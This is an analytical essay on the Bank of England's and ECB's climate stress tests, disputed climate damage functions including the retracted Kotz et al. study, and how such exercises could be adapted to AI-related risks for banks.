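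The spread of answers would show the minimum uncertainty in the estimates. If two banks' loss estimates for an identical loan differ tenfold, at least one must be wrong by a factor of more than three. Such a gap would be a good reason not to base capital requirements on either estimate. The supervisor would also learn which borrowers banks find hardest to assess and which banks regularly give unusual answers, though an unusual answer might be the best one.

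However, a narrow spread would not show that the estimates were right, because banks might use the same supplier's model, as many did for climate risk, or even ask the same AI model to assess the case. A supervisor would need an independent estimate, as Bank staff had for UK floods, but it would have much less evidence to base one on for AI.

If the same method were applied to an operational risk, such as a three-day outage at each bank's main AI provider, the results would differ mainly because the banks' systems differ. Banks could check part of their results in a drill, but they can't run a similar check on a call-centre company's probability of default in a hypothetical future economy.

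Repeating the cases each year would show whether banks' views were converging. The Bank of England expected differences on shared borrowers to narrow as banks learned from the CBES. But banks that had seen the published range might also move towards the middle to avoid standing out. A supervisor could check for this by adding new cases every year. If banks agreed on the old cases but still differed widely on the new ones, they would probably have learned the expected answers without getting better at judging the risk.

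## How firms said they would respond, and what that meant for the system

The CBES calculated losses as if banks and insurers would do nothing in response for 30 years. Real firms would stop lending to some borrowers, raise their prices and look for new business. A reaction that protects one firm can hurt its customers or other firms. The Bank of England and the ECB both wanted to know about these reactions. The Bank of England asked about them separately from the losses, while the ECB let banks include them in the 30-year projections.

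### The effect of a fixed balance sheet

The Bank of England said in its 2019 discussion paper that it wanted to test firms' current business models to learn how much those models would have to change. It used firms' balance sheets at the end of 2020 to represent the models. Keeping the balance sheets fixed also meant that banks did not have to guess whom they would be lending to in 2045.

The Bank of England applied the rule strictly. If a loan had five years left at the end of 2020, the lender had to treat it as still having five years left in 2031, when governments act in the Late Action scenario. In reality, an oil producer with such a loan would have had to repay or refinance it by the end of 2025, and the lender could have refused to renew it. Banks therefore projected losses on many loans they would have had several chances to drop. The Bank of England concluded that the rule had probably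 raised projected losses overall.

For some loans the rule had the opposite effect in later years, because banks did not replace borrowers who defaulted. Suppose a lender has 1,000 credit card customers, of whom 200 are risky and default at a rate of 10% a year, while the other 800 default at 1%. In the first year, 2.8% of customers default. After ten years most of the risky customers have defaulted, and the rate falls to about 1.8% although nobody's finances have improved. A real lender would have taken on new risky customers.

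The rule was least suited to general insurers, which mostly sell cover for a year at a time and so can raise prices or withdraw long before 2050. The rise in annual UK losses that insurers projected is therefore better read as an estimate of how much more their customers would have to pay.

### What the ECB's banks did with more freedom

The ECB held banks' balance sheets fixed in its three-year scenario to measure the vulnerability of existing loans. It let banks change their lending in the 30-year scenarios to see what strategies they would choose.

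Many banks chose to lend less to heavy emitters, which reduced the losses they reported. Banks' lending to the electricity and energy sector in 2050 was 50% lower in the hot house world scenario than in the orderly scenario. The ECB found that such cuts made cumulative losses in the seven highest-emitting industries lower in the hot house world than in the disorderly scenario, and in some cases lower than in the orderly one.

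In an invented example, a bank expects to lose 2% of its lending to power companies in an orderly transition and 3% in a hot house world. If it lends €10 billion in the first case and €5 billion in the second, it reports losses of €200 million and €150 million. The more dangerous scenario shows the smaller loss because the bank assumes it can halve its lending.

To stop lending to an industry, a bank needs its borrowers to repay, and they usually need another lender to do that. If every bank plans to halve its lending to the same industry, some cannot do so without causing defaults. The ECB's loss figures include the benefit of each bank's exit but not the cost of all the banks leaving together.

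The ECB also learned less about banks' strategies than it had hoped. Banks mostly gave the same answers in all three scenarios, saying they would reduce lending to the most polluting industries and either support the others or let lending to them follow their growth. Although 59% of banks described actions covering a significant part of their corporate lending, most of the plans had no concrete targets.

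The CBES had an advantage over the ECB's test because firms reported their reactions on separate forms, listing each action, when they would take it, and its effect on their losses and lending. They also had to plan as if the scenario were unfolding and they didn't know what came next. The Bank of England could therefore see a firm's losses before and after it reacted, and how much of the improvement depended on the firm being able to exit its exposures. The ECB's long-term figures combined the losses with the effects of banks' reactions.

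### The first answers: existing plans

Separate questions did not produce much more imaginative answers. Most firms in the CBES already had a strategy for reaching net zero emissions, and they largely gave it as their response in every scenario. Banks planned their largest cuts in lending to oil and gas extraction, oil refining and mining. They planned similar cuts even in the scenario with no additional climate action, where the main danger is physical damage.

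Their plans for growth varied more. In the two transition scenarios, banks expected to lend much more to renewable energy companies and developers of electric vehicle batteries. They also expected to finance construction work such as insulating homes and building flood defences. They saw far fewer opportunities in the scenario with no additional action. Insurers planned much smaller changes to their investments than banks did to their lending, because they preferred to press companies to change before selling their shares and bonds.

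The industries that banks planned to leave made up only a small part of their corporate lending, so each bank could regard its own withdrawal as manageable. But if the combined withdrawals cut off funding to oil and gas producers before renewable energy could replace their output, energy could become scarce and expensive across the economy. The Bank of England noticed this risk only because it could read all the plans together.

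### Adding competitors to the scenario

The Bank of England (2022) launched a second round on 9 February 2022 and gave firms until 31 March to answer. All the original participants took part. They answered a small number of questions and did not have to update their loss projections.

In two of the questions, the Bank changed the assumptions behind firms' first answers, asking them to suppose that their competitors were taking similar actions, and then that their losses were double their original projections. It also asked for more detail on how firms judged borrowers' transition plans, whether vulnerable households would need public support, and new business, which firms could not assume they would be the first to pursue.

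The question about competitors was the most productive. Banks recognised that they might be unable to withdraw credit from smaller companies without making them insolvent if those companies could not borrow elsewhere. Suppose a bank decides not to renew a £2 million loan to a small engineering company. In the first round, the bank could assume that another bank would take over the loan and that it would be repaid in full. But if every bank is withdrawing, the company cannot repay. If the bank then recovers 60% of the money, it loses £800,000, which it might have avoided by renewing the loan.

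Some banks said they would manage such customers' borrowing limits instead of withdrawing quickly. Others pointed out that their cuts would fall mainly on large companies, which can more easily raise money elsewhere. Firms also accepted that green investments would be less profitable if everyone wanted them.

Doubling the losses changed firms' plans less. Firms said they would act faster, but they did not plan to cut total lending to carbon-intensive industries by much more. The Bank of England doubted that they could speed up easily, because faster cuts might push some borrowers into default. General insurers said they would buy more reinsurance, including different kinds, and pass the cost of higher claims on to customers. Doubling was not an extreme assumption, because banks' estimates for the same borrowers had differed so widely.

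The Bank found some answers credible and well considered, and others less coherent. It had already seen firms struggle to think through their responses, partly because they had to guess what form climate policy would take. Seven weeks of written questions were unlikely to produce precise results, but they required few resources and exposed a weakness in plans that had looked sensible when each bank was considered separately.

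### Home insurance and mortgages

The Bank of England (2021) included both banks and insurers to capture interactions between them. The clearest example involved flooding in the No Additional Action scenario.

Insurers' answers implied that around 7% of the UK households they covered could lose their insurance because no insurer would take them or they could not afford the premium. Part of the reason was the end of Flood Re, a scheme run by the government and insurers. An insurer can pass a home's flood risk to Flood Re for a fixed price, which keeps cover affordable in high-risk areas. Under current law the scheme ends in 2039, and the Bank told firms to assume that insurers would then refuse to cover many of the homes the scheme had protected.

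An insurer can stop covering a home at the next annual renewal, even though the bank may have lent against it for 25 years. Without insurance, the home is worth less, and a new lender may refuse it as security. When the current mortgage deal ends, the owner may have to stay with the existing lender on its standard variable rate, which is usually more expensive. Higher payments make default more likely, and if the uninsured house floods, the bank also recovers less.

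Following the Bank's guidance, the banks assumed that insurance coverage would fall from 95% of homes to 90%, so about 5% of insured households would lose it. The insurers' figure was higher, at 7%. Bank staff thought the insurers had underestimated flood losses, so even that figure could have been higher.

The losses would also be geographically concentrated. A tenth of postcode districts accounted for 45% of the banks' mortgage losses in this scenario, and a tenth accounted for two-thirds of the increase in insurers' annual losses on UK homes and other retail cover. If every district had the same number of insured homes, and all the households losing insurance lived in a tenth of districts, 70% of the insured homes there would lose cover. That is an extreme case, but it shows why a bank with many mortgages in one flood-prone region should not rely on the national average. Banks and insurers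 identified broadly similar areas as being at risk.

In the second round, firms suggested keeping a public flood scheme and extending it to homes built after 2009, which Flood Re excludes to avoid encouraging building in risky places. Firms had an obvious interest in proposing this, because it would move some of their risk to someone else. Still, the finding was useful to the government because it showed that a decision about one scheme in 2039 could determine whether many households kept both their insurance and access to a normal mortgage.

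### Effects that never returned to the scenario

The Bank of England identified these reactions but did not recalculate the economy to include them. It had set the paths for output, house prices and unemployment before firms answered, and the No Additional Action scenario did not explicitly allow for less credit and insurance in the areas most at risk. A full calculation would have followed a loop:

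1. Insurers raise premiums or withdraw from flood-prone areas.
2. Banks lend less on homes there, and house prices fall further.
3. More owners are unable to remortgage, and some default.
4. Banks lose more than they projected and reduce their lending again.

The CBES covered the first step and part of the second and third. Corporate lending had a similar gap. If banks stopped funding oil producers too early, energy prices could rise and weaken companies in every other industry, but banks' projected losses did not include this.

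Including the missing feedback loop would probably have increased the projected losses, though nobody can tell by how much from the published results. It could also have changed which firms suffered. If an insurer withdraws before a flood, it avoids the losses, and the bank that holds the mortgage bears more of them. Adding up the two firms' separate projections does not capture that transfer.

Later exercises have given feedback a larger role, starting with the Bank of England's two-round *System-wide exploratory scenario* in 2023–24. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches system-wide exploratory scenario exercise focussing on private markets* (2025) describes a successor, launched in December 2025, that examines how banks, funds and other investors in private markets would react to a severe global downturn. Participants receive combined feedback after the first round and can update their answers,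 according to A&O Shearman's *BoE launches scenario phase of SWES on private markets*. The final report is due in 2027. Two rounds still let firms react to each other's responses only once, but that is enough to reveal plans that cannot all succeed together.

### A second round on AI

An AI exercise could adapt all five of the CBES questions.

| Second round of the CBES | Possible version for AI |
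|---|---|
| **Your competitors take similar actions** | Every customer of your AI provider moves to the same substitute on the same day |
| **Your losses are double your estimate** | The outage lasts twice as long as your plan allows |
| **You have no head start on new business** | Your competitors make the same savings from AI, and customers demand lower prices |
| **How do you judge borrowers' transition plans?** | How do you judge your provider's recovery plan? |
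| **Would households need public support?** | Which services would you expect the authorities to keep running? |

Suppose ten banks use one AI provider to screen payments for fraud, and the provider fails. Eight name the same substitute, and each reports that it could switch within a day, but the substitute has spare capacity for only three. In a second round, the supervisor would tell the banks how many others had chosen it and ask what they would do if they were turned away. Any bank that had reserved capacity by contract would be safe. The others might all name the same third provider, in which case the supervisor would need another round.

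The banks could not supply all the facts. The failed provider's other customers, such as hospitals and retailers, would also be looking for a substitute, and only the substitute would know how many it could serve. The substitute might also run in the same data centres as the provider that failed. The supervisor should therefore question the AI companies too, just as the Bank of England needed insurers' answers to understand mortgages. The supervisor may have little power to make a provider answer if the Treasury has not designated it as critical.

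Firms could also cause problems by halting automated decisions at the same time. Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in a model that many lenders use to approve loans. Each lender plans to switch it off and have staff decide instead, but the staff can handle only 15% of the usual applications. Customers could go elsewhere if only one lender did this, but if all of them did, most applicants would have to wait, and small companies that need to renew an overdraft might run out of cash. Each lender's caution would then increase defaults for all of them, much as in the second round of the CBES.

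Written questions should work better for these cases than they did for climate. They concern near-term decisions that people make, and a bank can answer them by counting its staff or reading its contract, without imagining government policy in 2040.

The same approach would suit lending to companies that AI might displace. Lenders to software companies may all plan to stop renewing loans at the first sign of trouble, each assuming that someone else will refinance the borrowers. Insurers could also exclude AI-related claims at the next annual renewal while banks still count on the cover.

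A supervisor should also separate losses from banks' reactions, as the Bank of England did. Each bank would first report its losses from an outage with no substitute, then its losses if it switched as planned. A bank that reported only the second figure could look safe for the same reason that losses in the hot house world scenario looked small in the ECB's results.

### Reactions made by software

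The CBES relied on managers to describe in writing what they would do. Such answers are much less useful when software decides how to react. A manager can state an AI trading system's limits, such as the largest position it may take and the loss at which staff would shut it down. But the manager may not know what the system would do within those limits in a market unlike any in its training data, especially if other systems were responding to its trades.

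The CBES offers little guidance on AI trading systems. The Bank of England left out trading books, partly because their contents change so often that a balance sheet from one date has limited relevance to a scenario lasting decades. An AI system that trades all day may make even that morning's balance sheet out of date.

Firms could instead run the AI system in a test environment, so that the supervisor would see its behaviour rather than a manager's prediction of it. The supervisor would supply a set of falling prices, and each firm would submit the orders its system produced, along with the version of the model it had used. The supervisor would add up the orders, estimate how far they would move prices and send the new prices back for a second round. But in a real market the systems could react to one another many times in a second, so two rounds would cover only the start of a fall. The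 Bank's planned simulations of AI trading agents could include far more rounds.

Written answers would still be useful for learning when firms would switch their systems off, because people usually decide that in advance. If ten firms each set their systems to stop trading after a 5% loss, they could all stop at almost the same time, and anyone who still needed to sell would have trouble finding a buyer. Each firm would consider its own limit prudent. A supervisor could find the problem by asking all ten firms for their limits.

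## The disputed estimates of economic damage

Every bank and insurer that used the NGFS's estimates of physical risk relied on a damage function, and economists have never agreed on one. In November 2024 the NGFS adopted a new damage function that greatly increased the projected losses. The paper behind it was retracted by its authors 13 months later. A supervisor who builds an AI scenario will have to choose among economic estimates that are at least as disputed.

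### One shock, three different losses

The simplest damage functions need only the global temperature:

**loss of output (%) = a × (warming in °C)²**

William Nordhaus, the economist who introduced such equations about three decades ago, used this squared form. Aerts, Stracca and Trzcinska report in *Measuring economic losses caused by climate change* that his 2017 version gives a loss of around 8.5% at 6°C of warming. That makes *a* about 0.24, so 3°C of warming reduces output by about 2%. The squared form is an assumption, because nobody has observed a modern economy at 3°C of warming. A steeper curve can fit today's losses equally well and predict catastrophic losses at higher temperatures.

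Most recent damage functions come from statistics on past weather and growth. Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026), in *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, give the usual equation, which in words is:

**growth = effect of climate + country effect + year effect + error**

The country effect captures whatever makes one country grow faster than another in most years, and the year effect captures worldwide events such as a financial crisis. Economists use the remaining variation to estimate how growth changes in an unusually hot or wet year. They then apply that estimate to the climate projected for later decades.

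The estimated damage depends heavily on how long warming slows growth. Suppose an economy with an output of 100 would grow by 2% a year without warming, reaching 181 after 30 years. If a lasting 1°C rise at the start cuts growth by one percentage point in the first year only, output reaches about 179 instead. If it cuts growth by that much every year, output reaches about 135.

| How long growth stays lower | Output after 30 years | Loss compared with no warming |
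|---|---|---|
| **One year (temporary)** | 179 | 1% |
| **Ten years (semi-persistent)** | 164 | 9% |
| **Every year (permanent)** | 135 | 26% |

All three cases look the same after the first year, and the semi-persistent and permanent cases still look the same after ten years. An economist with a perfect ten-year record therefore could not determine which of those two was right, and real records are far from perfect. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), a review of the evidence, describes an early study's support for permanent effects as suggestive but statistically ambiguous.

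Published damage functions differ widely. Aerts, Stracca and Trzcinska compared a selection of them under current climate policies in *Understanding the economic losses from climate change*. Depending on the function, the projected world economy in 2100 was between 2% and 45% smaller than it would be without further warming.

### The switch in November 2024

Earlier NGFS scenarios used a damage function by Kalkuhl and Wenz (2020), which covered only average temperature and assumed that its effect was immediate. The NGFS thought this function was likely to understate losses, so it used the 95th percentile of the function's range of damage instead of the middle.

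For Phase V, the NGFS switched to a function from *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published in *Nature* in April 2024. The new function added rainfall and day-to-day changes in temperature, and it allowed a climate shock to reduce growth for up to ten years. Projected losses of world output in 2050 rose from 2–5% to 7–15%, depending on the scenario. NGFS (2024) attributed most of the increase to the longer-lasting effects.

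Those figures understate the change because the NGFS also went back to using the middle of the range when it switched damage functions. The increase would have been greater if it had compared the middle estimates of both functions.

Aerts and colleagues at the ECB defended the choice by arguing that the new function used more data and covered more aspects of the climate than the old one. They added that its losses were near the top of the published range, which suited a risk assessment because a low estimate could leave banks unprepared. This second argument would justify a deliberately severe scenario even if the science was uncertain. But the NGFS presented the function mainly as the latest scientific evidence, so users had less reason to treat 15% as a pessimistic case.

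The NGFS also released the new scenarios quickly, less than seven months after the paper appeared. The Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error* reported that, during peer review, one of *Nature*'s anonymous reviewers had found the results hard to believe because they seemed too large for damage that was not fully persistent. The reviewer later approved the paper.

### Uzbekistan and the correlated regions

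In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. In the first, *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025) removed one country at a time from the data and recalculated the results. Most removals made little difference, but removing Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss in 2050 from 19% to 6%, and the loss in 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%.

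The data for Uzbekistan wrongly showed output falling by almost 90% in 2000 and rising by more than 90% in some regions in 2010. According to the World Bank, the country's growth ranged from −0.2% to 7.7% over 40 years. A small country could dominate the result because this kind of regression minimises squared errors. An error of 90 percentage points on one observation counts as much as errors of three points on each of 900 observations.

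The other critique concerned uncertainty. Kotz and colleagues divided countries into regions, about 20 per country on average, which gave them many more observations. They treated the regions as largely independent. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, measured the correlation between regions in the growth that the model left unexplained. The correlation averaged 0.65 within a country, where 1 would mean that regions moved in perfect step, and was close to zero between countries.

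For estimating an average, 20 regions with a correlation of 0.65 contain about as much information as one and a half independent regions. Once Schötz allowed for the correlation, average temperature no longer had a statistically significant effect on growth. The economic results of high and low emissions became distinguishable in 2049 in the original paper, but remained indistinguishable until at least 2100 in the corrected version. Emissions may still do economic harm, but these data cannot show how much.

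Kotz and colleagues corrected the Uzbekistan data, changed how their model controlled for underlying economic trends, and estimated a loss of 17% in 2050. Hsiang objected that they had changed the experiment to get the answer they wanted. Kotz and colleagues may have had good reasons for the new controls. But dropping Uzbekistan and keeping the original method gave a loss of 6%, so much of the 17% seems to depend on the change of method.

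They also widened their range of uncertainty to allow for correlation between nearby regions. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that this did not solve the problem, because regions far apart can still belong to the same economy. The authors replied that the correlations weakened with distance. Schötz's figures show this weakening between countries but not within them. For regions of the same country, the average correlation was 0.65 when they were less than 1,000 km apart and 0.66 when they were further apart.

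### What the retraction affected

On 22 August 2025 the NGFS told users that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results" and that the new version still needed peer review. The statement described the central estimate fairly but left out the wider uncertainty, which matters at least as much in a risk assessment.

The authors retracted the paper on 3 December, after *Nature* decided the changes were too extensive for a correction. They and their institute took full responsibility in PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) and said they would submit a new version for review.

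The NGFS told users the same day to take the retraction into account when they applied Phase V (NGFS, 2025). It could say precisely which results depended on the paper because it had listed them in a cover note the month before.

| NGFS output | Did it use the retracted estimates? |
|---|---|
| **Economic results that include physical risk, alone or combined with transition risk** | Yes |
| **REMIND-MAgPIE runs in which climate damage affects the transition** | Yes |
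| **Losses of output calculated directly from the damage function** | Yes |
| **Other results for transition risk alone** | No |
| **Losses from extreme weather** | No, these came from Phase IV |
| **Short-term scenarios** | No |
| **Earlier phases** | No |

The CBES and the ECB's 2022 test used Phase II scenarios, so the retraction did not change their results. A bank that took only carbon prices from the standard Phase V transition scenarios could keep using those prices. But a bank that had used the combined path for output, inflation or interest rates had no corrected path to replace it.

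The NGFS promised an updated method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. As of 5 December 2026, it does not appear to have released those scenarios or named a new damage function. For a year, users have had to choose between an older function that the NGFS considered too mild and a newer one that no valid publication supports.

The NGFS has also set up an independent scientific advisory committee for future scenarios. The committee would be most useful if it could delay adopting new research until someone had tried to find flaws in it. The test that revealed the Uzbekistan problem required no new data, and Kotz and colleagues had made their data and code public.

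### The case that the losses were exaggerated

Some critics think the problem goes well beyond one paper. Hopper (2026), writing for the Bank Policy Institute, a US banking trade group, focused on the ten years of delayed effects. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* summarises the objection that the function added up effects that stayed the same each year, when they should probably have faded. In the earlier example, a ten-year effect reduced output by 9%. If the effect halved each year, the loss would be about 2%.

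Emmerling and colleagues tested nine damage functions against actual growth between 2011 and 2019. They started with IMF growth forecasts, which do not account for future weather. They then adjusted the forecasts for the losses each function implied, given the weather that followed, and checked whether this made the forecasts more accurate.

The best damage function removed about 6% of the forecast error. Correcting only for the IMF's average optimism removed 9%, so the functions may have helped mainly because they lowered forecasts that were already too high. The most severe function, by Bilal and Känzig, made the forecasts worse on average. It implied shrinking output in several countries whose economies had grown.

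The test did not include the retracted function, but it did include the older one by Kalkuhl and Wenz, which removed 1.6% of the error. Emmerling and colleagues left that function out of their combined estimate, which excluded functions that were clearly worse at explaining differences between countries. The Kalkuhl and Wenz function is therefore a doubtful fallback for banks that have stopped using Phase V. Emmerling and colleagues used the five functions they kept to estimate that warming since 2010 had reduced European output in 2023 by about 1%.

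A test over five-year periods provides little evidence about 2100. Emmerling and colleagues acknowledged that a small error in annual growth, in either direction, could compound into a very large one over decades.

In *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, Curtin and Burgess (2026) doubt that better statistics can solve the problem. The effect of temperature differs between countries and changes as people get richer and adapt. A regression has to ignore some of these differences, because there are too few observations to estimate them all. Economic disasters and booms that happen to coincide with unusual weather can then distort the result.

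*Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, Pielke's commentary on their work, gives an example from an influential 2015 study by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel. Six to nine of the study's roughly 6,500 observations accounted for 25–33% of the estimated damage. Hsiang, who helped find the Uzbekistan error, had therefore co-written a study with a milder form of the same weakness.

Pielke concluded that the whole literature was flawed. Curtin and Burgess were more careful and said their work did not dismiss the harm from carbon emissions. Garvin Jabusch replied to readers who took the paper as proof that climate change has little economic effect. He pointed out that the paper concerns the limits of the data, and an effect that economists cannot measure may still be large.

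The EDHEC Climate Institute defends the larger estimates. Its researchers used different data, without the Uzbekistan error, and found losses similar in size to those of Kotz and colleagues. This is useful evidence that the result did not come entirely from one bad dataset. It is much weaker evidence against Curtin and Burgess's criticisms, because another statistical estimate from past weather can share the problems they describe.

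### The case that the losses are far too small

Other critics think the scenarios leave out the worst dangers. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) criticizes an older method, in which economists compare incomes in hot and cold places and use the difference to estimate the damage from global warming. Across US states, temperature explains only about 10% of the variation in output per person. The paper argues that even a stronger relationship would be a poor guide. A hot state can buy food from a cooler one, but trade cannot make up for harvests failing everywhere.

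Newer methods, which follow each place over time, avoid that mistake, but they still rely on weather data from the recent past, which includes no ice sheet collapse and no year at 3°C of warming. The NGFS acknowledges that its long-term scenarios leave out tipping points (thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system change irreversibly), as well as migration and other indirect social effects. Aerts and colleagues noted that the scenarios also leave out conflict.

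Critics also object to the growth built into the scenarios. In the ECB's long-term scenarios, the economy grew by 57–65% by 2050 in every case, including the hot house world. Carbon Tracker made the same complaint about Phase V in *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions*, after the NGFS raised its loss estimates. Deducting 15% from the $281 trillion of world output projected for 2050 leaves $239 trillion, still more than twice the 2015 figure. Because the modellers assume growth first and then subtract the damage, only a very large loss could make the world poorer than it is today.

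The University of Exeter and Carbon Tracker surveyed 68 climate scientists for a report published in February 2026. Its lead author, Jesse Abrams, said that economic models missed cascading failures and compounding shocks, according to Common Dreams' *Scientists Warn 'Garbage' Models Underestimate Risk of Economic Collapse From Climate Crisis*. The report recommended that the NGFS publish ranges of damage, such as 44–88% of output at 3°C, according to Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*. In a separate report, Exeter researchers and the UK's actuarial profession warned that 2°C of warming by 2050 could cut projected output by 25%.

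The NGFS reasonably replies that many effects of tipping points take centuries, well beyond the scenarios' horizon, and that their size is very uncertain. The climate models it uses already include some important processes, such as the loss of Arctic sea ice. This reply is less convincing for migration or conflict, which could affect banks much sooner.

The growth assumption can also be defended. Economies may well keep growing in a warmer world, and a loss measured against a growing baseline is still a real loss. The critics are right that a model that assumes growth cannot test whether growth would continue. But their larger figures rest on the judgement of climate scientists, who have no special expertise in how companies and governments would adapt. The 44–88% range is more reliable evidence of how worried these scientists are than of how large the loss would be.

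The two groups of critics can both be right. Economists may have overestimated the effect of weather on growth in past data and still have left out dangers that cannot be inferred from that data. Raising the damage function to cover both the measured effects and the missing dangers, as the NGFS had done by using the 95th percentile, makes it impossible to tell which part of a loss is supported by evidence. A supervisor would do better to keep a modest statistical estimate and add specific events, such as a failed harvest in several regions at once.

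### Estimates of AI's effect on output and jobs

Economists disagree about AI in a similar way. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), used a formula that plays much the same role as a damage function:

**productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving**

Daron Acemoglu estimated that within ten years companies would find it profitable to use AI for tasks representing 4.6% of the economy, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by an average of 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade.

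Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth* (2024), put other published estimates into the same framework and got gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Over ten years, those gains would total from under 1% to about 13%. Goldman Sachs's *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023) estimated that AI could raise world output by 7% over about a decade.

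Some researchers think much larger effects are possible. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found it plausible that growth could become about ten times faster if AI could replace human labour across most of the economy, but they thought high confidence was not justified.

The estimates for jobs mostly measure exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could affect. Goldman Sachs estimated that the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs were exposed. Cazzaniga and colleagues at the IMF, in *Gen-AI* (2024), estimated that 40% of jobs worldwide were exposed, and 60% in advanced economies. They expected that AI would help workers in about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies and could reduce demand for workers in the rest. A bank therefore cannot assume that every exposed job will be lost, just as it cannot assume that every house near a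 river will flood.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what AI can do. Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on early experiments with chatbots, and AI has become far more capable since. Erdil and Besiroglu considered what would follow from AI that could do nearly everything people do.

Researchers also disagree about how long AI's effect on growth would last, as they do for climate. AI might raise output once, as companies automate a fixed set of tasks, or raise growth permanently by speeding up research. By year ten, a one-time gain of 7% spread over the decade would have almost the same effect on output as a permanent increase of 0.7 percentage points in annual growth. After 30 years, the permanent increase would have raised output by about 23%, compared with 7% for the one-time gain.

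However, a range for total output is less useful to a lender for AI than it was for climate, because AI can help some borrowers and ruin others. Two economists who both expect a 7% gain in output could expect very different numbers of defaults. A supervisor should therefore set separate assumptions for output, employment and each industry's revenue.

One advantage of AI estimates is that economists can check some of them soon. They could copy the IMF test by comparing the actual revenue of call centres or translation companies with forecasts made before AI spread. The effect might be large enough to see in those industries. Detecting it across a whole economy would be much harder, because the forecast errors in the IMF test averaged about 6% of output per person, as large as many of the ten-year estimates of AI's effect.

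### Preparing for the next retraction

Supervisors can't avoid disputed research, but they can limit the damage when an estimate fails. The NGFS could identify the affected results because it had kept most of its physical and transition results separate, but users could not repair the combined results. An AI scenario should likewise model job losses, a fall in share prices and an outage at an AI provider in separate modules, and publish the losses from each module both separately and combined. If new evidence discredited the estimate of job losses, banks could still use the results for the outage.

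Adding losses from separate modules can count the same damage twice. The NGFS warned users against simply adding losses from the new damage function to those from extreme weather it had modelled separately, because the function already included extreme rainfall. BBVA Research's *Damage Functions* (2026) gives banks similar advice. An AI scenario could have the same problem, since a fall in software companies' share prices may already reflect the revenue they are expected to lose.

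Every result should also come with the version and date of the research behind it. Pielke includes the CBES in his list of institutions that relied on disputed climate research, and mentions that later NGFS scenarios used the method of Kotz and colleagues. The Bank of England had finished the CBES almost two years before the paper by Kotz and colleagues appeared, but a quick reader could easily conclude that the paper's retraction undermined the CBES. For AI, the date of the evidence matters as well as the date of publication, because a paper from 2026 may rely on experiments with models from 2023.

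A range of damage estimates needs to cover more than the statistical uncertainty in one study. The NGFS published a wide range around its new estimate, but the range came from the same function and faulty data. Climate policy researchers often run several damage functions instead. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) includes some functions that model damage to the level of output and others that model damage to growth. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) repeats its analysis with two alternatives to its main function, one of which implies a loss of only about 2.1% at 3°C. An AI exercise could use three published estimates in the same way, provided they came from different methods and data. If a bank's losses barely changed across the estimates, the dispute would matter little for that bank.

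Finally, supervisors need a record of who has relied on which estimates. The US government and the World Bank had used the analysis or data of Kotz and colleagues for financial planning, according to the Daily Herald. The NGFS posted its warnings on its website, where a bank that had downloaded the scenarios a year earlier could easily miss them. With a register of users, the NGFS could have written to each one and asked which decisions depended on the affected figures.

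The record should include datasets as well as papers. *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, a study of a different subject, also used the regional economic data that contained the Uzbekistan error. Its researchers knew about the critique and used national figures for that country instead. Other researchers may have used the same data without knowing about the error. Similarly, several estimates of job losses from AI could appear independent but all rely on a single survey of which tasks AI can do.

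## What the results were used for

A supervisor would have struggled to defend a capital charge based on such uncertain estimates, and both the Bank of England and the ECB ruled one out. They still expected their exercises to change how firms managed climate risk. The ECB has since imposed penalties on two banks for missing climate deadlines, while the Bank of England has mostly revised its guidance.

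### What the supervisors promised

The exercises took a lot of work for banks, which gave the ECB around 60,000 data points for the loss projections alone, according to Usherwood and Liesegang. In return, neither supervisor published individual firms' results or raised capital requirements directly in response to large projected losses. A bank could therefore admit to a weak model or a risky loan book with little penalty.

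| | CBES | ECB 2022 test |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital** | The Bank would not use the exercise to set climate-related requirements | No direct effect on capital |
| **Remaining route to capital** | Findings could inform later work on requirements | Findings could affect scores in the annual supervisory review |
| **Published** | Aggregate results | Aggregate results |
| **Sent privately to each firm** | Feedback on its submission and what to improve | An assessment comparing it with similar banks |

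The ECB had promised that the results would not affect capital directly, but this left room for an indirect effect. The ECB can add two amounts to the minimum capital that every bank must hold: Pillar 2 requirements, which are binding, and Pillar 2 guidance, which is a recommended further cushion for bad times. In its FAQ on the test, the ECB said that the results could still affect the binding requirements through a bank's scores in the annual review. The review does not score climate risk separately, but poor climate governance could lower a bank's overall governance score.

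EU law requires the ECB to run a stress test every year as part of its supervisory review. The climate exercise was the test for 2022, so the ECB could hardly have avoided using the findings in supervision.

### From feedback to penalties in the euro area

The ECB told banks to improve even in areas where it had given them positive feedback. It published some examples of good practice with the results and promised fuller guidance by the end of 2022. The better banks had obtained climate data directly from customers, built credit models for individual companies and set concrete targets for their lending. No bank did everything well, but the good examples came from a range of countries and business models, so the ECB had some reason to think other banks could copy them.

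In November 2022, after a separate review of how banks managed climate risk, the ECB sent each large bank a letter setting deadlines for that bank. The later deadlines, listed in Mondaq's legal commentary *ECB Sanctions For Failure To Comply With Climate Stress Tests*, required banks to build climate risk into their governance, strategy and risk management by the end of 2023, and into their capital planning and stress tests by the end of 2024. If a bank missed a deadline, the ECB could issue a binding decision with a penalty that built up for each day of delay.

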